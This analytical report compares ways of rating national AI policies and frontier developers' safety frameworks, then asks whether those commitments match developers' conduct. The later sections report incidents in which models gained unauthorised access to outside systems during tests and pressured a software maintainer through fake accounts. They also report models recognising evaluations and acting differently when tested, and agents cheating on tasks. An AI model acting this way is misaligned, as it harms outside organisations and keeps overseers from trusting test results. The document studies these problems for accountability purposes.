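The assessors count businesses as part of a country's readiness, and a company's experts could help in an emergency. But a government also needs to be able to respond when a company refuses to cooperate or stops publishing. Counting documents that companies publish also favours countries that host frontier developers, where an accident during internal testing is most likely to begin. A separate rating for what officials can do without the company's help would be more useful for judging whether a government could act.

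### Scoring policies on paper

Prabhakar and colleagues designed a method that avoids several of these problems by assessing only what official policies provide. They examined seven countries and treated the EU separately. An assessor collects all the official documents in force or adopted by a fixed date, including laws, strategies, budgets and guidance, rather than scoring one well-known law. The collection normally excludes state and provincial law, so SB 53 would not count.

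The framework has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic effects. The assessor divides each criterion into smaller questions and scores each from 1 for "absent" to 5 for a fully specified policy, citing the provision that supports the score. Investigations and fines do not add points. Corland would therefore score well above Dovia, whose only rule would not count, while Estmark would get nothing for its bill. A country can score highly for a law it never enforces, which is the opposite weakness to that of the World Internet Conference assessment.

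Prabhakar and colleagues handle missing evidence better. If assessors cannot tell whether a provision exists, they mark the question "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. Suppose a country scores 4 on two of three questions, and the assessor cannot find a usable text for the third. Its average is 4, with a note that only two-thirds of the questions have scores. Treating the missing text as an absence would score the third question 1 and lower the average to 3. Governments could exploit this rule by withholding their weakest documents, so readers need to see how many questions went unscored.

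The framework also scores a policy's legal force separately from its detail. As an illustration, Prabhakar and colleagues give the EU and South Korea a 5 for the legal force of their AI acts, and give Singapore a 2 because its guidance is detailed but voluntary. Singapore could still score highly on another question about how clearly its policy describes good practice.

The overall score is less useful for judging frontier risk. Each category counts for 20 percent of the total, each of the five safety criteria for a fifth of that, and the question on standards for advanced AI for a third of one criterion. That question therefore makes up about 1.3 percent of the total. A country with no standards for advanced AI could score 1 on that question and 5 on everything else, and still get 4.95 out of 5 overall. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly tell readers to look first at the results for each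 category, but this country would still average 4.73 in the safety category.

They have not yet scored any country's full set of policies. Their next step is to have several people score the same documents independently, and to measure how closely the scores agree before the scorers discuss their differences. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh say researchers reviewed the evidence for their ratings, but do not report how often two researchers working separately would have given a country the same tier.

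## Scoring the safety frameworks of companies

Rating a company's safety framework is a narrower task than rating a country, because most of the evidence is in one document. In a study from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of the same twelve companies that METR compared. They scored each framework on 65 criteria.

### Criteria, weights and scores

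The criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI. Banks have also long used some of the governance practices, such as having a board risk committee. Stelling and colleagues sorted the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how it thinks they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers its risk tolerance and the thresholds that follow from it. Risk treatment covers safeguards and checks on whether they still work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

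For each criterion, a researcher gave the framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Zero means the framework does not mention the subject, 50 means it covers the subject reasonably well but leaves important gaps, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

The weights reflect the researchers' own view of how much each criterion matters. A criterion's share of the total score is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the categories above it. Governance makes up 25 percent of the total, oversight makes up 20 percent of governance, and a board committee for risk makes up half of oversight. The committee therefore accounts for 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 2.5 percent of a company's score.

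If w₁ to w₆₅ are the weights, which add up to 1, and s₁ to s₆₅ are a company's scores on the criteria, then:

company's score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆₅s₆₅

When a company can achieve the same aim in two ways, for example by proving that its security is adequate or by having outsiders verify it, only the better result counts.

The peer ceiling uses the same weights but replaces each s with m, the best score that any of the twelve companies achieved on that criterion:

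peer ceiling = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₆₅m₆₅

With two invented companies and three equally weighted criteria, the calculation looks like this:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 75 | 0 | 25 | 33 |
| Company B | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Best score | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

Company A could raise its score from 33 to 50 by copying what Company B does on the second criterion. Neither company does well on the third criterion, so they cannot improve on it by copying each other.

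The ceiling is probably slightly too high. If a researcher scores one company too generously on a criterion, that score can become the best one and count toward the ceiling, while a score that is too low by the same amount usually drops out. Adding companies to the sample can also raise the ceiling but never lower it.

### How the twelve companies scored

Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21, Google DeepMind with 20, Microsoft and Amazon with 18 each, xAI and Nvidia with 16 each, Magic with 11, Naver with 10 and Cohere with 8. The median was 18 percent, and the peer ceiling was three times as high, at 54 percent.

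The median slightly overstates the industry's performance because it excludes the six companies that promised a framework at the Seoul summit but had not published one. Counting them as zeros would lower the median to 13.5.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling | Gap between median and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% | 31 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% | 22 points |
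| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% | 33 points |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% | 55 points |

Governance has the widest gap because most of the good practices are already in use, but at different companies. G42 was the only company with a formal risk committee at management level, and Anthropic the only one with a clearly dedicated executive risk officer. OpenAI and Naver had strong board oversight. A company could adopt all of these practices without new research. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for it may not exist yet.

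Good practice is also scattered within each dimension. A company that adopted the best performer's whole approach in each of the four dimensions would score (32 + 28 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 37.5 percent, only slightly more than Anthropic. To reach 54 percent, it would have to match the best performer on each of the 65 criteria. On 16 of these, the best performer is outside the group that Stelling and colleagues call the frontier five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The frontier five may have something to learn from the companies that outscore them on these criteria. Companies with less capable models may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, because they do not expect to have to act on them soon.

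### Missing risk tolerances

None of the twelve companies stated its risk tolerance in full, with numbers for both probability and severity, so all of them scored zero on that criterion. A full statement might be that the company accepts less than a 1 percent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage.

Some companies put a number on severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set its threshold for malicious use at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but did not set a risk tolerance for loss of control. Meta scored highest, at 75 percent, on the easier criterion of describing unacceptable outcomes in words, because it listed specific catastrophes for each area of risk. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm"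 without defining it.

The severity of the harms a company promises to guard against is weak evidence of how cautious it is. Suppose two developers both promise to guard against an accident that would kill 1,000 people. One would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing it, or ten expected deaths a year. The other would accept at most a 1 in a million chance per year, or one expected death every thousand years. Their frameworks could be worded identically, and no regulator or auditor could tell from them which company had taken too much risk.

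Scores were nearly as low on two other criteria. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and Amazon, G42 and Nvidia scored 10 percent or less. OpenAI's first draft framework, from 2023, included a team effort to find new categories of risk, so a frontier developer can evidently make such a commitment. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 30 percent, for describing conditions that its safeguards should meet, such as a model being unable to carry out tasks on its own, but it did not explain how to measure whether a model meets them.

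A hypothetical company at the peer ceiling, matching the best of the twelve companies on every criterion, would still score zero for a numerical risk tolerance, 10 percent for seeking unknown risks and 38 percent for safeguards against loss of control. It would also score zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, because none of the twelve made that promise. The ceiling shows how far companies could improve by copying one another, but a company that reached it could still be badly prepared.

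### Newer frameworks and newer scores

Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. By June 2026, three of the five frontier companies had published newer frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic was on version 3.2, Google DeepMind had moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, and Meta had issued a new Advanced AI Scaling Framework that covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI's framework still dated from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025.

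A major policy change can have little effect on the total score because a single criterion can carry little weight. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50 percent for its policy on halting development, a criterion worth 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 3.25 percent of the score. If they gave the conditional promise in the newer policy zero, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points. It would fall just behind OpenAI, but a reader who saw only the totals would hardly notice that the company had given up its best-known commitment. Anthropic's new risk reports and outside reviews might also earn back some of the lost points.

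SaferAI has scored companies several times, first in October 2024, when it used all their public documents, including research papers. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that by July 2025 SaferAI was scoring the frameworks on 65 criteria. In that round, SaferAI rated no company's risk management maturity better than "weak", and the five leading developers' scores were within two points of those in the later study. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the 34 percent for Anthropic and the 54 percent ceiling describe the 2025 documents, not the ones now in use.

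### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on much more than their frameworks. Its latest index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** what tests a company and outsiders carried out on its main models.
- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents, privacy and military use.
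- **Safety frameworks:** the quality of the published policy.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability:** the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** openness about models, incidents and lobbying.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew best. The panel includes the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, as well as Zeng, who co-led the World Internet Conference's assessment of countries. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

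| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
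| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute's text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires. Z.ai (the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud have no framework of their own. Both still got a D- for safety frameworks because the reviewers gave some credit for signing general commitments and having dedicated safety teams.

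Grades for frameworks have risen even as companies loosened their promises to pause. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a C for their frameworks and Google DeepMind a D+. A year later all three had higher grades, although one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers may have thought fuller documents outweighed weaker promises. Outsiders cannot check this, because each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

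### A rubric for judging quality

Before either of these assessments, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a more direct way to judge whether a framework would work. The rubric has 21 indicators under seven criteria, and graders grade each criterion from A to F.

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
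| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff responsible |
| Can outsiders confirm both? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Graders judge credibility by looking for a clear causal path from the company's tests and safeguards to lower risk, evidence that each step works, and agreement among experts. They judge robustness by asking whether the framework leaves a margin of safety and would still work if any one measure failed. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal.

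The feasibility criterion could reverse some judgements. Suppose a company promises to stop all development if its safeguards fall short, whatever its rivals do. Stelling and colleagues would give that promise a high score because it is firm. Graders using the rubric might mark it down if they doubted that the company could keep it. They could still prefer it to a promise full of exceptions, since a policy that is easy to follow may do little to keep risk acceptable.

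Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to collect grades. Researchers could survey independent experts, preferably more than 20. They could run a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. Or auditors could apply the rubric with access to confidential documents and staff. Only the auditors would learn much about whether staff have the time and authority to carry out the framework.

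The rubric's main weakness is that its most important questions are the hardest to answer consistently. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that graders may disagree or struggle to tell six grades apart, and that the seven criteria probably should not count equally. They applied the rubric only to invented frameworks, so it has not produced a ranking of real companies to compare with the other rankings.

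### Why the rankings differ

Stelling et al. and the Future of Life Institute's panel both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Their agreement about frameworks is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that domain, although the panel gave its own grades.

Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21 percent to 20, while the panel gave Google DeepMind the better overall grade. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring only written commitments, whereas the institute also counts research and published test results. Meta had described how catastrophes might unfold and how it would watch for new risks after release. Google DeepMind had used more optional wording, such as that its safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary".

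That explanation covers the overall grades, but the panel also preferred Google DeepMind on frameworks alone, giving it a C and Meta a C-. The panel read newer versions of the frameworks than Stelling and colleagues did, and valued different things. It credited Google DeepMind for matching its security measures to RAND's levels and criticised Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks. The gap between the two companies in Stelling and colleagues' study is also too small to mean much. They gave Google DeepMind zero for board oversight of risk, and a score of 50 percent on that one criterion would have raised its total by 1.25 points, more than the gap.

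xAI shows how much the choice of subject matters. It came joint eighth of twelve in Stelling and colleagues' study, helped by the second-highest score for modelling risks, because it had set out five critical steps in making a chemical or biological weapon. The institute's panel failed it overall, with an F for current harms that reflected reports of its chatbot Grok producing sexual images of minors. A framework score would not change because of such an incident.

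The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. If a company's weakest dimension determined its overall score, OpenAI would lead with 28 percent, followed by Anthropic with 21. xAI would fall to 5 percent, tied with Cohere for last place, because its framework contains so little on safeguards. Anthropic's narrow lead in the published ranking depends on its governance score. OpenAI has the higher average across the other three dimensions, at about 33 percent to Anthropic's 29.

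### Objections to the scores

Developers can fairly object that the scoring criteria come from older industries. Aviation and nuclear power improved their practices over decades, with many accidents to learn from, while company safety frameworks have existed only since 2023. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They chose a demanding standard because regulators and investors may expect the frameworks to give the same assurance as risk management in other industries.

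The peer ceiling is the better answer because it compares companies with one another instead of with airlines. It works well for governance, where a company at the median could gain 55 points by copying its peers. It works less well for risk analysis, because a company cannot copy a method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe if nobody has one. The company could still say what probability it would accept.

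Scores depend heavily on the criteria used. In 2023, researchers working with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies on 42 practices recommended by the British government, and the best company reached 82 percent. Anthropic's 34 percent two years later does not mean that standards collapsed, because Stelling and colleagues asked for practices that some developers may not yet know how to carry out, while the British list described what the government thought developers should do at the time. Percentages from different assessments should not be compared, and a score of 34 percent does not mean that a company is 34 percent of the way to being safe.

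More seriously, the researchers scored whether a company made a commitment and how fully it described it, not whether the commitment was good. A company could score well for a detailed capability threshold that was set too high to catch a dangerous model. Amazon scored 74 percent for its security measures, the highest of the twelve companies, after describing them over nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. Those details are useful, but a company with equally good security and a shorter description would have scored less. OpenAI scored 90 percent for having a group that advises its leaders on safety, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that the leaders can overrule the group.

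Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit and reply that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards work. They also argue that companies should publish the practices being scored, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. Outsiders have no reason for confidence if a framework omits unknown risks, but the search described in a higher-scoring framework might still be a poor one. Reading the document also cannot show whether the company carries out that search.

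Scores depend on the people who give them. One researcher first scored three of the four dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team discussed differences until few remained. This makes the scores more consistent across companies, but it does not show how often two people working separately would have agreed. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions so that readers can dispute any score.

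The institute's panel is larger and more varied, but its members' reasons are harder to examine. Some of the institute's indicators also reflect a position on AI policy. For one indicator, companies receive credit if they endorsed a call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. A company could reject that call and still have a careful safety framework.

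## Whether written commitments match what developers do

A good framework score predicts safe conduct only if the company follows its framework and following it reduces harm. Outsiders can look for evidence of both in compliance records, incidents, tests of model behavior, and reviews by experts to whom the company gives internal access.

### Compliance records

There is still little public evidence about compliance. California does not have to publish incident figures until January 2027, and the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Even a year without fines would be weak evidence of compliance, because a regulator will learn of most breaches only if the company or an employee reports them. Signatories to the EU Code have to record departures, but outsiders may never see those records.

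The promise to publish a framework is the easiest Seoul commitment to check. METR counted twelve published frameworks, but that count does not show whether the companies followed them.

It can also be unclear which document a company has to follow. Zvi reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If the law applies only to the compliance framework, a developer could depart from its better-known safety policy without breaking the law. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi calls Anthropic's safety policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. Auditors can do little with such a plan beyond recording changes to it.

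Some of the best evidence of lapses comes from companies' own disclosures. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that agents had run unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A rival that disclosed nothing would have a cleaner public record even if it had just as many lapses.

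Developers can also do more than their written commitments require. Amodei says Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's thresholds do not cover cyberattacks, so this delay would not raise the company's score for written commitments.

### Incidents depend on who looks for them

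On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, they found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed.

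Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases of similar severity. The known total had risen from three to four because an outside group needed the records, and a company that never searched would have reported none. Incident counts therefore depend partly on how thoroughly a company searches.

The causes also span several of the usual categories of a framework. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A company could have an excellent written policy on securing its tests and still train a model with those faults.

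The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that July. During one of its cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

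Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models noticed they were being tested.

### Tests that models recognise

A safety test is useful if the model behaves as it would in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

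Models can detect an evaluation without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier tests by the institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent, so a tester who relied on the model's remarks would have missed most cases.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if it does not change the model's behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure whether it does by examining models' internal workings. In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic barely estimated whether this made the model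 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect.

A test can become much less informative when dangerous models recognise it, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 percent of new models are dangerous. Safe models pass a test 95 percent of the time, and dangerous ones that don't recognise it pass 20 percent of the time. If none of the dangerous models recognise the test, a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to 2.3 percent. If they recognise it 96 percent of the time and then behave exactly like safe ones, they pass 92 percent of the time (0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.20), and a pass lowers the probability only to 9.7 percent.

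Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases.

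Success seems to have depended most on how the models interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The researchers caution that they matched test cases to real ones only roughly and that six models is a small sample.

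OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore rank models usefully even when it gives the wrong rate of misbehaviour. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough also needs to know the rate.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model believed it was in a simulation. This is sensible because a model may be wrong about whether it is in one, as Mythos 5 was. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model recognised that it was being tested.

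### METR's October review

Reviewers with inside access can examine more than test results. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions.

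Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" as of July 2026, up from "very low" in its previous report. METR's best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

This distinction affects how long the conclusion will hold. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, the risk is low even with poor monitoring. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and the developer must then rely on the safeguards that METR found less convincing. A reader who saw only the agreed rating of "low" might wrongly assume that METR had endorsed Anthropic's safety measures.

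Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a serious problem for framework scores, because scorers read the public documents.

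Anthropic had itself listed some of the relevant limitations, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed and might have stronger hidden abilities. So the disagreement is partly about how much those limitations should reduce confidence.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated AI research twice in 2026. In each of the three reviews, it accepted the company's risk rating but raised a significant objection.

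| Review | What METR could see | Risk rating METR accepted | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Very low | The report's evidence did not support its conclusion |
| October: misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Low | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November: automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

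In the May review, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to judge how much its model could do. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had relied on the report alone, but it accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests. A company can therefore reach a correct conclusion through a poor process, and an assessor who checked only the conclusion would not notice.

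### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

The November review came close to directly testing a written commitment. One way for Anthropic to cross its automated research threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress in a way that looks likely to last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

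METR interviewed Anthropic staff and studied internal data the company supplied over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR read that analysis alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

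Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that it did not trigger the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi argues that Anthropic could not have been confident of this after METR's findings. His argument is open to some doubt, because METR's central estimate concerned a newer internal model, the estimate's range extends well below a doubling, and speed on well-specified tasks may overstate overall progress. Anthropic's conditional promises to delay a model and its compulsory outside reviews apply only past this threshold, so the company itself judges whether its strictest duties have begun.

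Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to the November findings, writing that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. He promised a report on where the company stands relative to its policy.

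In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account, arguing that METR has too few staff (about 35) and social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money.

The point about authority is the strongest. METR can publish an objection, subject to any redactions, but it cannot stop a release or compel a company to hand over records. The point about independence looks weaker after the October and November reviews, in which METR criticised Anthropic on important matters. METR still has conflicts of interest, but they have not stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings.

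### Framework scores beside cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat, meaning they seek a better grade without doing the task properly. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports results from 25 test scenarios. The table lists these results alongside each company's place in Stelling and colleagues' ranking of twelve 2025 frameworks.

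| Company | Framework rank | Model and cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2nd | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 5th | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | Joint 8th | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

If Neon represents Google, the two rankings differ only in the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. This is weak support for the framework scores, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of four companies would match at least this closely, a one-in-six chance. If Flash represents Google, the company falls from third place to last. Google has one framework, so no framework score could have predicted both results.

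Results also depend on the choice of test. Attacks that hid malicious instructions in requests succeeded only 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time against two other Google models, but 94.3 percent of the time against a model from Nvidia, whose framework scored the same as xAI's. Measured cheating rates may also be too low if monitors miss some cases, a problem that UK AISI acknowledges in its own work on cheating.

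The two measurements were taken a year apart. Anthropic rewrote its policy in between, in February 2026, so the score describes a document that no longer governed the model Gray Swan tested. A richer company might also have more lawyers to write its framework and more researchers to train its models, which would make the two measures agree even if the framework had no effect. These comparisons cannot validate the framework scores or the cheating rates.

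### Designing a validation study

A study of frontier developers that came as close as possible to Harter and colleagues' work on software would follow roughly these steps:

1. Two people score each company's framework separately on a fixed date, before anyone collects results, and publish how often they agree.
2. The researchers name the outcomes in advance. Good candidates are departures from the company's own commitments, the time it takes to notice a failed safeguard, and harmful actions per million agent tasks.
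3. One outside team searches every company's records with the same tools and the same effort, so that careful companies don't look worse for having searched harder.
4. The team studies real use as well as tests, because models seem to suspect a test less often there.
5. The researchers compare models of similar ability and repeat the exercise whenever a company substantially changes its framework.

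The outcomes need construct validity, meaning that they measure what matters. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on a test that counted refusals but would fail people who needed help. Measuring safe conduct by counting completed safety documents would have the same defect.

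The results should also separate compliance from effectiveness. If companies with high scores keep their promises more often than other companies but take as many harmful actions, the score predicts compliance, but the promises are too weak. If they break their promises as often as other companies, the score measures only how well the promises are written.

The small number of companies would be the hardest obstacle. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a study of 12 companies would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a link only if the correlation were about 0.73 or stronger. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 companies. Following each company through several versions of its framework would help, because researchers could compare its later results with its earlier ones. However, results from the same company are not independent.

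Several developers have already admitted the same reviewers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Participation was voluntary, however, and the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to decline. A law requiring participation would remove this selection bias.

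### Which problems a maturity model can detect

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. It sorts unresolved problems by whether the science is missing, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to apply methods that experts already agree on. The same categories apply to the difficulties of judging developers' conduct.

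| Difficulty | Example | What a maturity assessment can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing science | Nobody can reliably infer a model's behaviour in use from a test it recognises | Whether the company admits the uncertainty, but not whether its tests work |
| Conflict with established methods | Safety standards start from a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single use | That the company departs from the standard, but not which of the two should change |
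| Failure to implement | A filter has a gap that nobody notices for eleven months | The weak checks that allowed it, if assessors examine records and daily work |

Maturity models are best suited to failures of implementation, because an assessor can ask who checks a filter, how often, and what happened the last time it failed. Someone who only reads the framework would miss the gap, since Anthropic itself did not know about it for months. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and an assessor could confirm in an afternoon whether a particular company does. It is much harder to establish whether the list is complete, because methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

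Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have few listed problems because researchers understand it too poorly to describe them. A maturity score with few low marks may be misleading for the same reason. They also left monitoring, review and reporting out of their study to keep it manageable, although most evidence of compliance depends on these activities.

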